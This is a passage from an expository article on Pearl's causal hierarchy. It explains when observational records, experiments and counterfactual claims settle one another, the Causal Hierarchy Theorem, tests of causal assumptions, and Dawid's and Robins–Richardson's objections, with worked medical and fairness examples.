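In model A both sides are 1/4, while in model B they are 1/4 and 3/8. So no statistical test on records of X and Y can detect this confounding without further assumptions.

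Finally, researchers use L2 to write down the premises from which they derive causal conclusions. Mossé and colleagues take Pearl's example of smoking (X), tar in the lungs (Z) and cancer (Y). Suppose that smoking affects cancer only through tar, and that hidden factors such as a person's genotype may influence smoking and cancer but don't directly influence tar. Two of the premises are then

P([X=x] Z=z) = P(Z=z | X=x) and P([Z=z] X=x) = P(X=x).

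The left-hand premise means that making people smoke would give them as much tar as smokers already have. The right-hand premise means that changing the tar in people's lungs would not change whether they smoke. Together with similar premises about cancer, they make it possible to calculate the effect of smoking from records alone.

L1 statements can't establish the premises. If X := U and Z := X, with P(U=1) = 1/2, then P([Z=1] X=1) = P(X=1) is true, because both sides are 1/2. If instead Z := U and X := Z, the joint distribution of X and Z is the same, but the equation is false because the left-hand side is 1.

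### What L3 is for

L3 can express how far an outcome depended on a treatment or exposure. The probability of necessity is the chance that someone with both the exposure and the outcome would not have had the outcome without the exposure. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that someone with neither would have had the outcome if exposed:

PN = P([X=0] Y=0 | X=1 ∧ Y=1)

PS = P([X=1] Y=1 | X=0 ∧ Y=0)

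The table compares them with the average effect and with the PNS, the proportion of all patients whom the treatment would save.

| Model | Average effect | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Treatment example | −0.15 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.075 |

Model B shows why necessity and sufficiency need separate formulas. In that model, every treated survivor would have survived without the treatment, but every untreated patient who died would have survived with it. Models A and C differ on all three probabilities, so L2 cannot define any of them, though experimental results limit the PNS to a range.

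Attribution to an individual case uses the same kind of formula. Suppose a patient dies after a treatment and the family blames the hospital. The claim that the patient would probably have lived without the treatment is

P([X=0] Y=1 | X=1 ∧ Y=0) > 1/2.

This is false in model A and true in model C, so even a perfect trial of the treatment might not settle the dispute.

Another use is to state that a treatment makes no difference to anyone:

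P([X=1] Y=1 ∧ [X=0] Y=0) = 0 ∧ P([X=1] Y=0 ∧ [X=0] Y=1) = 0.

An L2 sentence can state only that the treatment makes no difference on average, which is also true in model C, where the benefits and harms cancel out. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) contains a more general contrast. L2 formulas can encode a causal ordering of the variables, whereas L3 formulas can enforce a particular causal graph, which specifies the direct inputs to each equation.

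Mediation also needs L3. The indirect effect of exercise on heart disease through cholesterol (translated into L3 in the previous section) is the risk if everyone exercised minus the risk if everyone exercised but kept their no-exercise cholesterol. A biologically unrealistic example shows why L2 is not enough. A coin flip decides who exercises. Each person is suited to either high or low cholesterol, with equal probability, and no one can observe which. Exercise lowers everyone's cholesterol from high to low. People who exercise get heart disease exactly when their cholesterol level doesn't suit them, and people who don't exercise always get it.

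In one version of this story, people who don't exercise have the cholesterol level that suits them, and in another they have the level that doesn't. No intervention can distinguish the two versions, because which level suits a person matters only if they exercise. In both, half the population would get heart disease if everyone exercised. But if everyone exercised and kept the cholesterol level they have without exercise, nobody would get heart disease in the first version and everybody would in the second. The indirect effect is therefore +1/2 in the first version and −1/2 in the second.

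Counterfactual fairness, a criterion that Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that a decision about a person would have been just as likely had they belonged to a different group. Let G be the group, Q a test score and D the decision to hire. For high-scoring members of group 1, the criterion is

P([G=0] D=1 | G=1 ∧ Q=1) = P(D=1 | G=1 ∧ Q=1).

Suppose the employer hires exactly the applicants with high scores. If G and Q follow the equations for X and Y in model A, a person's group does not affect their score, and the criterion holds. If they follow model C, every high scorer in group 1 would have scored low in group 0, so the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is 1. The two cases agree on L2, so an audit that only compares hiring rates under interventions cannot distinguish them.

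### Languages between and beside the rungs

Adding events that join an actual fact to one conditional is enough to make L2 more expressive. We can see this by comparing models A and C. The probability of Y=1 ∧ [X=1] Y=1, "the patient survives and would survive with the treatment", is 1/2 in A and 1/4 in C.

If the treatment has only two values, this small addition is enough to define the PNS:

PNS = P(X=1 ∧ Y=1 ∧ [X=0] Y=0) + P(X=0 ∧ Y=0 ∧ [X=1] Y=1).

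The formula works because every patient's actual outcome shows one of their two responses. With more treatments it can fail. Suppose there are two new drugs for a disease from which nobody recovers untreated, and nobody has taken either drug yet. In one model both drugs would cure the same half of the patients, and in another they would cure opposite halves. Joining a fact to one conditional doesn't distinguish the models, because the facts are the same for everybody. But the probability that both drugs would cure a patient, which L3 can express, is 1/2 in the first model and 0 in the second. Mossé and colleagues note that there is an infinite hierarchy of increasingly expressive languages between L1 and L3.

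The arithmetic that a language allows also affects what it can express. Mossé and colleagues compare four versions, which allow comparisons between probabilities, comparisons between conditional probabilities, sums, or polynomials. The first is the weakest and the last the strongest, while each of the middle two has sentences with no equivalent in the other. With polynomials, for example, one can require P(Y=1) to be 1/√2 by stating that its square is 1/2. No sentence about sums can do this, because every satisfiable one has a model in which all the probabilities are rational. Polynomials still distinguish no more models than sums do, because sums can already distinguish any two different distributions, since there is always a rational number between two different probabilities.

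Barbero and Virtema (2023), in *Expressivity Landscape for Logics with Probabilistic Interventionist Counterfactuals*, divide causal language in another way. Their models consist of a table of cases and a set of causal laws, and the probability of an event is the proportion of cases in which it occurs. Their basic language can compare the probability of an event with a number or with the probability of another event, but it has no sums or products. They then add two conditionals, one for observation (⊃) and one for intervention (□→). The claim that a sick, untreated patient would have at least a two-thirds chance of recovery if treated becomes

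(Sick=1 ∧ Treated=0) ⊃ (Treated=1 □→ Pr(Sick=0) ≥ 2/3).

Adding either conditional makes the basic language more expressive, but the two resulting languages are incomparable. Observation alone can't distinguish two models that have the same table but different laws. If only intervention is available, one can't always state that one event is at most three times as likely as another. For events that exclude each other, observation can express this by stating that the first makes up at most three quarters of the cases where either occurs. So in Barbero and Virtema's setting, observation is not a lower rung than intervention. Ibeling and Icard's L2 does contain L1, because all their languages allow polynomials and can therefore express conditional probabilities.

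Even with both conditionals, Barbero and Virtema's language can't, in general, compare probabilities under different conditions, though it can compare two probabilities under the same condition. Comparing across conditions requires multiplying probabilities, whereas every sentence of their language reduces to linear inequalities once we fix the causal laws. As they point out, the language therefore can't compare how well patients do on two different treatments when nobody assigned those treatments. L1 can express that comparison, although it can't express the sentence about the sick, untreated patient.

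## When lower-rung facts settle higher-rung ones

The two-coin models A, B and C from the previous section show that lower-rung facts can leave higher-rung questions open. But three hand-picked models can't establish how common this is, and lower-rung facts might still settle every higher-rung question in most models.

Bareinboim and colleagues call such a case a collapse. Rung 3 collapses to rung 2 relative to a model M if every model with the same endogenous variables and the same L2 theory as M also has the same L3 theory. Collapse is defined analogously for other pairs of rungs. Where there is a collapse, we can calculate the higher-rung answers from any model with the right lower-rung probabilities, even if its equations aren't the true ones, because the answers are the same in every such model.

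A theory contains exact probabilities, which would take infinite data to establish. Whether collapse occurs therefore does not depend on sample size.

### Copying a coin

A collapse occurs in an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, where X is a fair coin and Y copies it: X := U and Y := X. In any other model with the same L2 theory, P([X=1] Y=1) and P([X=0] Y=0) are both 1, so Y copies X in every background setting, apart from settings with total probability 0. Since Y depends on X and the model is recursive, X can't depend on Y. The background alone therefore determines X, and makes it equal to 1 with probability 1/2.

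Suppose experiments show that Y is always 1 when X is set to 1 and always 0 when X is set to 0. These results settle every counterfactual about X and Y. For example, the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is 1, and whenever X and Y were both 1, Y would have been 0 had X been 0. Rung 3 therefore collapses to rung 2 in this example. Rung 2 doesn't collapse to rung 1, because the observational records also fit a model in which X copies Y.

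The collapse happens because Y's response to each intervention is certain. Usually, knowing how common two things are doesn't tell us how often they occur together. If half the people in a room have brown eyes and half own a car, the proportion with both could be anything from none to half. But if everybody owns a car, exactly half have both. Likewise, if p is the survival rate when everyone takes a drug and q is the rate when nobody does, the PNS is at least p − q (and at least 0) and at most the smaller of p and 1 − q. In the copying model, p = 1 and q = 0, so both limits are 1.

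Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, point out that rung 3 always collapses to rung 2 in a model with no randomness. Each intervention has only one possible result, and a list of those results answers every counterfactual question. This condition is stronger than having deterministic equations, which every SCM has, because the result of each intervention must be certain even to someone who doesn't know the background setting.

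Ibeling and Icard also construct a collapse in which every variable is random. In a two-variable version, a coin flip determines who gets a treatment, everyone who gets it survives, and a second flip determines whether an untreated patient survives. Experiments fix the PNS at 1/2, because the treatment would save exactly the patients who would die without it.

### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such cases are exceptional, a result called the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. Informally, the three rungs remain distinct for almost every SCM. Formally, under a suitable encoding of the classes of SCMs that share an L3 theory, the set of classes in which any collapse occurs has Lebesgue measure zero. Bareinboim and colleagues see the theorem as a mathematical basis for the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out".

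"Almost every" only makes sense relative to some space of models. The set of all SCMs is awkward to measure, because renaming background factors or adding ones that have no effect produces a different model without changing any answer. The theorem is therefore about classes of models, where each class contains all models with the same L3 theory and corresponds to a list of numbers.

Ibeling and Icard's standard form for SCMs describes a background setting only by how each variable would respond to the values of the earlier ones. If X and Y have two values each and X comes first, then X can be 0 or 1, and Y can respond to X in four ways: always be 0, always be 1, copy X, or take the opposite value. That makes eight kinds of background setting, and a class of models is a list of eight probabilities that add up to 1. For three two-valued variables in a fixed order there are 128 kinds, and for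 four there are 32,768.

We can treat a list of K probabilities as a point in a K-dimensional cube. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the possible lists for two variables fill a seven-dimensional region of an eight-dimensional cube. Lebesgue measure generalizes length, area and volume, and a set of measure zero takes up no volume in the region, just as a line has no area. If we pick a class at random from the region, the probability of getting a collapse is 0 under a uniform distribution or any other smooth one, meaning one that doesn't concentrate probability on sets of measure zero.

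An outcome with probability zero can still be possible. The copying model is a valid point in the region, with probability 1/2 for each of two kinds of background setting and 0 for the other six.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem to models whose variables are coarser than those of the system they describe. Outside a set of measure zero, a coarse model's agreement with the detailed system on one rung still doesn't guarantee agreement on a higher rung.

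### Why records never settle interventions

The result is stronger for the lower two rungs. With at least two variables, rung 2 never collapses to rung 1, and this holds for every model, not just almost every model. The proof starts from any model and constructs another with the same observational data but different experimental results.

A model in which no variable affects any other can reproduce any joint distribution. Such a model, which goes back to work by Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti in 1981, works like a deck of cards. Each card lists one possible combination of values for all the variables, and the combinations appear in the same proportions as in the records. The background factor determines which card is drawn, and each variable takes the value on that card, regardless of the other variables' values. If interventions have any effect in the original model, the card model is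 the rival we need.

If they have none, we add an effect that the records can't show. Ibeling and Icard pick a combination of values for X and Y that actually occurs, such as "treated and survived", and stipulate that these patients would have died without the treatment. Their records stay the same because they were all treated, but fewer patients would now survive if we withheld the treatment from everyone.

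Both steps work on the records of the treatment example, in which 44.2% of patients survive and 21.5% are treated survivors:

| Model | Survival if everyone takes the drug | Survival if nobody does | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original equations | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Card model | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0 |
| Card model in which treated survivors needed the drug | 0.442 | 0.227 | 0.215 |

All three models have the same joint distribution of blood pressure, treatment and survival, though the drug is harmful in one, useless in another and beneficial in the third.

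Rewriting one equation can change the effect of an intervention without changing any observed value. In the dice example, Bareinboim and colleagues replace the equation for X, the sum of the dice, with "twice the first die, minus Y", where Y is still the first die minus the second. X has the same value as before for every roll. But forcing Y to be 0 now makes X twice the first die, which raises the probability that X is 10 from 1/12 to 1/6.

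Rung 3 can't collapse to rung 1 either, since every L2 sentence is also an L3 sentence.

### Why experiments almost never settle counterfactuals

A rival that agrees with a model on every experiment is harder to build, because adding or removing a dependence usually changes some experimental result. The proof instead moves a small probability, ε, between background settings so that the changes cancel out.

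Ibeling and Icard show this in a model with a treatment that nobody currently takes. X is therefore 0 in every background setting, and the settings differ only in whether the patient would survive with the treatment and without it:

| Kind of patient | Survives if treated | Survives if untreated | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives either way | yes | yes | 1/2 | 1/2 − ε |
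| Treatment would save them | yes | no | 0 | ε |
| Dies either way | no | no | 1/2 | 1/2 − ε |
| Treatment would kill them | no | yes | 0 | ε |

Here ε can be any number between 0 and 1/2. To get the altered model, we turn some patients who would live either way into patients whom the treatment would kill, which lowers the survival rate under treatment by ε. We then turn equally many patients who would die either way into patients whom the treatment would save, which raises the rate back by ε. Neither change affects survival without treatment. So in both models, half the patients survive whether we treat everyone or no one. Intervening on survival doesn't affect who gets treated, so the models agree on all of L2.

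But the PNS, the probability that the treatment would save a patient, rises from 0 to ε. The probability that a patient who died untreated would have lived with the treatment rises from 0 to 2ε. If ε is 0.1, the treatment would save a tenth of the population and kill another tenth, so even a perfect trial would find no average effect.

The same trick works in nearly every model with two-valued X and Y in which X comes first. For the patients who go untreated, the records show what fraction survive. Experiments show how many patients in the whole population would survive if treated, and subtracting the treated survivors gives the number of untreated patients who would survive if treated. So we know this group's survival rates with and without treatment, but not how many of its members would survive either way. We can therefore shift ε within the group as before, unless one of the two rates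 is 0% or 100%.

The same reasoning applies to the patients who are actually treated. A collapse therefore requires each nonempty group to have a survival rate of exactly 0% or 100%, either with the treatment or without it. Each such requirement is an equation that the eight probabilities must satisfy, and the points that satisfy it form a slice with no volume, so collapse has measure zero. Specifying a class of these models takes seven numbers, and the L2 theory determines only five, leaving one open for each group.

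With more variables, the shift must also leave interventions on all the other variables unchanged. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that a small enough swap meets this condition for typical models, and they carry one out in the treatment example with ε = 0.005. Among resistant patients who have high blood pressure and would die without the drug, some would get the drug only with high blood pressure and others only without it. The swap removes 0.5% of the population from each of these two types and adds 0.5% who would get the drug whatever their blood pressure and 0.5% who would never get it. Every experiment gives the same result as before, but the proportion of patients who would survive whether we induced high blood pressure or prevented it rises from 17.5% to 18%.

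### Single questions and approximate answers

In the treatment example, the records are enough to prove, without any experiment, that at least 21.5% of patients would survive if everyone took the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues' corollary, that answering questions on one rung takes knowledge from that rung or a higher one, is therefore too strong if read as a claim about every question. The theorem only rules out a general method for answering all the questions on a higher rung from lower-rung facts without further assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues also warn against reading it as a proof that causal inference is impossible, since researchers normally combine data with assumptions about the causal structure.

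Even when the data don't fix an answer, they can narrow it down. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (2013) presents a general method for calculating such bounds. In the treatment example, suppose a trial has found the two survival rates, 25% with the drug and 40% without. Then the PNS is somewhere between 0 and 25%. If we also have the records, we can treat the two groups of patients separately:

- The actually treated are 29% of the population. Those who survive with the drug make up 21.5% of the population, and those who would survive without it make up 40% − 22.7% = 17.3%. So the drug saves at least 4.2% of the population in this group. It saves at most 11.7%, because only that many would die without it.
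- The actually untreated are 71% of the population. Only 3.5% of the population are in this group and would survive with the drug, so the drug would save at most 3.5%, and possibly nobody.

Together this puts the PNS between 4.2% and 15.2%. The true value is 7.5%.

The theorem also does not imply that the range is always wide. If 99% of patients survive with a treatment and 1% without it, the PNS is between 0.98 and 0.99. This is not strictly a collapse, but the range is narrow enough for most purposes. Models with near-collapses like this one occupy a positive volume of the space of models, so a randomly chosen model has some chance of having one.

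The theorem also defines "experiment" narrowly, as measuring L2 probabilities, but some experiments can measure more than that. For instance, researchers can ask patients which of several treatments they would choose and then assign each patient a treatment at random. This gives the joint distribution of a patient's own choice and their response to the assigned treatment, which is an L3 quantity.

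*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* discusses a criterion by Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) for when physical operations can sample a counterfactual distribution directly. They can unless the distribution requires two versions of the same variable in one individual. Suppose X affects W through Z. Observing W under treatment requires Z to take its value under treatment, so one can't also observe what Z would have been in the same patient without treatment. The PNS has the same problem, because it requires a patient's survival outcomes both with and without treatment. So even experiments that sample some counterfactual distributions directly can't detect the ε in the table.

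### Are real mechanisms typical?

A sceptic might reply that mechanisms in nature aren't drawn from a smooth distribution. The whole numbers have measure zero among the real numbers, yet the number of children in a family is always whole. If real mechanisms are deterministic or especially simple, they might all lie in the exceptional set, and we would learn little about them from the theorem. Ibeling and Icard note that measure-theoretic arguments are criticised for depending on the choice of measure, and they prove a topological version of the theorem that doesn't use one.

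The objection doesn't apply to the result about records and interventions, which has no exceptional set. Emadi's copying trees, with their single coin flip, are as simple as a model can be and nearly deterministic. Experiments settle every counterfactual in them, but records aren't enough even to tell one tree from another.

Emadi also describes a family of networks with more complicated wiring. A coin flip determines a root variable, and m middle variables copy it. Each of m final variables is 1 exactly when the root and every middle variable in its own chosen subset are 1. In the records, all the variables always agree, whichever subsets are chosen. For m = 10 there are 21 variables but 2¹⁰⁰ possible networks. If someone picks one at random, a learner that sees only records has at most a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of getting all the results of single-variable interventions right, however many records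 it sees. Ten well-chosen interventions would reveal the whole network.

A single deterministic history can also fail to determine what an intervention would do. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies causal models that fit the same history but predict different effects for an intervention, and describes them as a finite, deterministic case of the same underdetermination.

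The objection is more serious for counterfactuals, because determinism can produce a collapse there. However, the variables in the model must determine the outcome, which doesn't follow from nature being deterministic. The state of every cell in a patient's body may determine whether they survive, but a model of treatment and survival leaves nearly all of that in the background, where it acts as randomness. The objection is therefore strongest for systems such as electronic circuits, where engineers can measure and control nearly everything relevant, and weak for patients.

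Simplicity doesn't help much either, because models A and C are both very simple. Preferring model A because the treatment does nothing in it may be a sensible rule, but no experiment favours A over C. The formalism in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) splits models with independent background factors into two parts. The first part consists of the interventional probabilities, which experiments can typically test. The second specifies how an individual's responses to different interventions are related, a choice that no experiment can refute.

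Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, questions the semantics instead. A language model normally picks its output at random from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt. Suppose we ask one for its favourite colour, it answers "blue", and we want to know what it would have answered if we had asked for its favourite food. In an SCM, we would have to rerun the model on the new prompt with the same random numbers, and the answer could depend on how the software uses those numbers. Beckers treats the randomness as genuine chance, with no hidden setting to hold fixed, so we can find out what the model might have said by asking it about food.

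On this view, seeing, doing and imagining a different prompt all lead to the same probabilities, so associations settle the higher-rung answers to such questions. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because counterfactuals have a different meaning here than in SCMs. Beckers intends this meaning for cases of real chance, as opposed to ignorance of a hidden mechanism. It therefore seems reasonable for a language model if we ignore how its random numbers are generated, but not for a patient whose survival depends on unmeasured facts about their body.

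## Which causal claims and assumptions experiments can test

The ε construction in the previous section gives two models that agree on every experiment but differ on counterfactuals. To get exact counterfactual answers from experiments, researchers therefore need an assumption that rules out one of the two models. Using a precise account of what it takes to confirm a statistical hypothesis, Ibeling and Icard proved that more experiments can't confirm such an assumption.

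### Verifiable hypotheses

A random sample rarely contradicts a hypothesis outright. Even a fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row. Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, therefore allow tests to make mistakes, as long as the chance of a mistake stays below some limit, say 5%. A hypothesis is verifiable if there is a sequence of tests, one for each sample size, that meets two conditions:

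- If the hypothesis is false, each test has at most a 5% chance of accepting it.
- If the hypothesis is true, the chance of accepting it approaches 100% as the sample grows.

Replacing 5% with a stricter limit doesn't change which hypotheses are verifiable. The definition doesn't cap the sample size, so a test may need an enormous sample before it accepts a true hypothesis. A hypothesis is refutable if its negation is verifiable.

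"This coin lands heads more often than tails" is verifiable. If the true chance of heads is 0.6, the observed frequency will eventually be so close to 0.6 that a coin with a chance of 0.5 or less would almost never have produced it. "This coin is exactly fair" is refutable but not verifiable. A coin with a 0.5001 chance of heads averages one more head than a fair coin in 10,000 flips, while luck alone often shifts the count by 50. A test that nearly always accepts a fair coin as fair at this sample size will therefore nearly always accept the biased coin too. A larger sample could reveal this bias, but at any sample size a small enough bias will usually go undetected.

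Genin and Kelly's theorem generalises the example. Under mild conditions, the verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets of the weak topology, which specifies which distributions count as near each other. For finitely many variables with finitely many values, two distributions are near each other if they give every event nearly the same probability. A hypothesis is open if, whenever it is true of a distribution, it is also true of all distributions close enough to that one. A large enough sample can then distinguish that distribution from those for which the hypothesis is false. If a hypothesis is not open, it is true of some distribution but false of others arbitrarily close to it, and at any sample size some of those others produce almost the same data.

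### Unlimited data from every experiment

Ibeling and Icard extend this theorem to learners that can experiment. To make the learner's task as easy as possible, they give it a new sample at each step from every conceivable experiment and from passive observation. The hypotheses are now about the model's whole L2 theory, and the verifiable ones are again exactly the open ones.

They then consider the collapse set, the set of L2 theories that fix all counterfactuals. For a two-valued treatment and outcome, a collapse requires some survival rates to be exactly 0% or 100%, as the previous section showed, so changing a required 100% to 99.99% ends the collapse. If the relevant rates are all strictly between 0% and 100%, small enough changes keep them there. So there are theories without a collapse arbitrarily close to every theory with one, and sufficiently small changes to those theories don't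 produce a collapse.

A set of this kind is nowhere dense, like the whole numbers among the real numbers. A meager set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. Ibeling and Icard's topological hierarchy theorem states that the collapse set is meager for any number of variables, including infinitely many. This remains true if we know the variables' time order. It also remains true if we ask for less than the whole L3 theory, since experiments typically don't determine even single quantities such as the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS).

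A meager set contains no open set except the empty one, so no experiment can verify that a collapse has occurred. The result about assumptions follows. Suppose an assumption is true in at least one model and licenses arbitrary counterfactual inferences, meaning that any two models that satisfy it and share an L2 theory also share an L3 theory. There are two possibilities:

- Some model that satisfies the assumption has the same L2 theory as a model that violates it. Both models produce the same experimental data, so any test accepts the assumption equally often in both. No test can then accept it almost always when it is true and at most 5% of the time when it is false.
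- There is no such pair of models. The assumption is then equivalent to a claim about L2 theories alone, and every L2 theory that satisfies it is in the collapse set. The assumption is therefore not open, and so not verifiable.

The model in which Y copies a coin X is an example of the second kind. Suppose a trial treats 1,000 patients, who all survive, and leaves 1,000 untreated, who all die. This result would have a probability of 82% even if the true survival rates were 99.99% with treatment and 0.01% without it. The trial therefore cannot establish that the treatment always works and that nobody survives without it, a conclusion that would settle every counterfactual.

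### Unverifiable, unrefutable and unjustified

Experiments can refute some assumptions that they cannot verify. For example, a single treated patient who dies refutes the claim that the treatment always works. Other assumptions are refutable only in some circumstances. In the treatment example, a trial that finds 25% survival with the drug and 40% without it refutes the assumption that the drug harms nobody. But in the table with ε, the results of every experiment are consistent with both a treatment that harms nobody and one that kills a tenth of the population.

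There are also assumptions that experiments can neither verify nor refute. One is that the PNS is as large as the records and experiments allow. For every possible set of results, this assumption gives a definite PNS, and some model that fits those results satisfies it.

Such assumptions may still be justified. Exact physical laws are also unverifiable in Genin and Kelly's sense, for the same reason as the claim that a coin is exactly fair. Knowledge of how a drug works in the body may be a good reason to believe that it harms nobody. Ibeling and Icard are more critical of defending an assumption on the grounds that it excludes only a negligible set of models. There are many negligible sets, and one needs a reason for excluding that particular one.

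Dropping the limit on errors also makes more hypotheses learnable. Someone who believes that the treatment always works, and gives up that belief the first time it fails, will end up with the right belief either way. But they never reach a point at which they can be 95% sure. Dropping the limit doesn't help with assumptions that distinguish between models with the same L2 theory, because the data from those models never differ.

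Finally, experiments can verify some L3 sentences. If the survival rate with a treatment exceeds the rate without it by more than 90 percentage points, the PNS is greater than 0.9. The claim about the rates is open, so a large enough trial can establish it, and the bound on the PNS then follows without further assumptions.

### Dawid's objection

In *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) argued that we can't observe counterfactual outcomes or test any assumptions about them, even though our conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He also questioned a principle built into SCMs, that a patient either would have recovered with the treatment or would not have. He recommended using decision theory instead of counterfactuals. To decide whether to treat the next patient, we need the probabilities of recovery with and without the treatment, which are both L2 quantities.

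Dawid also appeals to what he calls Jeffreys's law, that two models should lead to the same inferences if no observation can distinguish them. Models A and C, the two-coin models with the same L2 theory, violate this law because they give different answers about whether a patient who died under treatment would have lived without it.

Dawid has not softened his opposition. In his lecture *Causal Inference Isn’t What You Think It Is* (2020), he proposed renaming the field "assisted decision making". In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), he replied to proposals by Pearl and others for personalised treatment, calling their approach "dangerously misguided".

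The dispute about treatment decisions is partly about what a decision-maker may care about. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) uses the example of the unit-selection problem, in which the decision-maker assigns a value to treating each type of person. Suppose a health official counts +1 for every patient the treatment saves and −2 for every patient it kills. Treating everyone then scores 0 per patient in model A and −1/2 in model C, where the treatment saves half the patients and kills the other half. An official who counts only survivors sees no difference between the models, because half the patients survive in both, with or without treatment. If the weights are +1 and −1, the score is the average effect, and the two officials agree. So counterfactuals matter to this decision only if killing a patient counts for more, or less, than failing to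 save one.

### Assumptions that join hypothetical worlds

James Robins and Thomas Richardson make a narrower objection. They use potential outcomes but object to assumptions that relate one person's responses under different interventions. In work with Wang, they call these cross-world assumptions.

One possible assumption is that, among patients with the same blood pressure, the doctor's choice is independent of how a patient would do with the drug and, separately, of how the patient would do without it. Each half of this claim involves only one hypothetical world. A stronger claim is that the choice is independent of the two responses taken together. Single-world intervention graphs, which Richardson and Robins introduced in 2013, split the treatment into the value a person would naturally get and the value the experimenter sets. They can express the weaker claim but not the stronger one,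 because responses to different settings of the same treatment never appear in one graph.

Cross-world assumptions often enter through a standard assumption about SCMs, that each equation has its own background factor, independent of the others. The exercise example from the section on expressive power had two versions that no intervention can distinguish, with indirect effects of +1/2 and −1/2, depending on whether people who don't exercise have the cholesterol level that suits them. In a third version, a separate coin flip decides their cholesterol level. Every experiment still gives the same results, but the indirect effect is 0. Independent background factors rule out the first two versions, because there the hidden fact about which level suits a person influences both cholesterol and heart disease. The independence assumption therefore implies an indirect effect of exactly 0, and no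 experiment on these variables could show that the assumption is wrong.

Robins and Richardson object that the number of such assumptions grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables, and that most research doesn't need them. Wang and colleagues note that the algorithms for identifying counterfactuals, including Shpitser and Pearl's, rely on background factors being independent.

Rejecting cross-world assumptions doesn't mean rejecting all of L3. Suppose we want the proportion of patients in the treatment example who went untreated but would have survived with the drug. The single-world claim about doctors is enough to calculate it from the records, by averaging over high and normal blood pressure:

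0.2375 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.9 × 0.0164 = 0.035.

Each product is the proportion of patients with that blood pressure, times the chance that they go untreated, times the recorded survival rate of similar patients who took the drug. The result matches the model.

### Laws, repeated trials and courts

In *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, Pearl (2000) replied to Dawid that counterfactuals have as much empirical content as scientific laws. Ohm's law, for example, implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been if the current had been different. Physicists can test the law even though nobody can pass two different currents through a resistor at the same moment.

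Pearl applies the same idea to a headache that went away after an aspirin. He reads the claim that the aspirin was responsible as a prediction that this person is more likely than average to benefit from aspirin next time. Researchers can test this prediction by following people through many headaches, if the relevant facts about each person stay the same.

Suppose models A and C describe a chronic illness with monthly attacks, and "survival" means recovering quickly from an attack. If a patient's background setting never changes, we can treat one attack and leave the next untreated. The two outcomes will always be the same in model A and opposite in model C, so repeated trials distinguish the models. If the background setting changes at random every month, the two outcomes are independent in both models, and we learn nothing about what would have happened in a particular month. We also can't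 run a second trial on a patient who has died.

Pearl also argues that Dawid's warning is self-defeating, because mistaken assumptions do no harm if our conclusions have no practical consequences, and any practical consequences would make the assumptions testable. But a conclusion can have practical consequences that don't test the assumptions behind it. A court that blames a hospital for a death may order it to pay damages, and we may still never learn whether the patient would have lived.

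Pearl's more persuasive argument is that scientists should insist on testable questions but need not require every term in a theory to be observable. Negative numbers don't count any collection of objects, but they are useful in calculations that end in a positive number. Similarly, a model with unobservable individual responses may help us derive a testable average effect. This argument supports using SCMs, but it doesn't justify every L3 answer calculated from them.

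But courts and doctors can't always avoid such questions, because they have to explain past events. According to Pearl, Dawid himself considers the question about the cured headache valid and important, although untestable. Wang and colleagues describe a case where someone offers you $10,000 for predicting a coin flip. You say "heads" and lose. Guessing "tails" is no better as a policy, but on this flip it would have won you $10,000. This answer is convincing even though no one can repeat the flip, because we know that a guess doesn't affect how a coin lands. Attributing an event to a cause depends on this kind of knowledge of mechanisms, and is only as reliable as that knowledge.

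Sometimes data alone can settle a counterfactual claim. In the treatment example, suppose the family of an untreated patient who died blames the doctors for withholding the drug. Untreated patients who died are 48.3% of the population. The records and a trial together show that only 3.5% of the population went untreated and would have survived with the drug. The probability that the drug would have saved this patient is therefore at most 0.035/0.483, or about 7%, far below the "more likely than not" standard. (The true value is 2.2%.) But if the family of a treated patient who died claims that the drug killed the patient, the same data are consistent with any probability from 0 to 1, so they cannot settle this claim even though it has the same logical form.

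### Sampling a counterfactual

Dawid's argument assumes that experiments never reveal a counterfactual. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) investigate when this is true. They call a distribution realizable if an experimenter can draw samples from it by physical actions, in every model that fits a given causal graph. An ordinary randomised trial replaces the patient's or doctor's choice with the experimenter's. Counterfactual randomisation leaves that choice intact and changes only the value that some later mechanism receives.

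One way to do this is to record people's choices before they act, as in the previous section's trial that asks patients which treatment they would choose. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version that interrupts an agent and counts the interrupted choice as its intention. In the treatment example, we could ask doctors what they are about to prescribe, write it down, and then decide by coin flip whether the patient gets the drug. With enough patients, the results would be:

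| Doctor's intention | Share of patients | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe | 29% | 74.1% | 59.7% |
| Don't prescribe | 71% | 4.9% | 32.0% |

The 59.7% is the L3 quantity P([X=0] Y=1 | X=1), the survival rate without the drug among patients who would normally get it. An ordinary trial gives only the averages over both rows, 25% and 40%, which would lead the hospital to abandon the drug. The table shows that the hospital should instead let the doctors decide.

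The experiment assumes that asking doctors about their intentions doesn't change those intentions. We can check this here because there are only two options, so the subtraction described earlier gives the same table from the records and an ordinary trial. With three or more drugs, the subtraction no longer gives that table, so the new kind of trial provides information that the older kinds don't.

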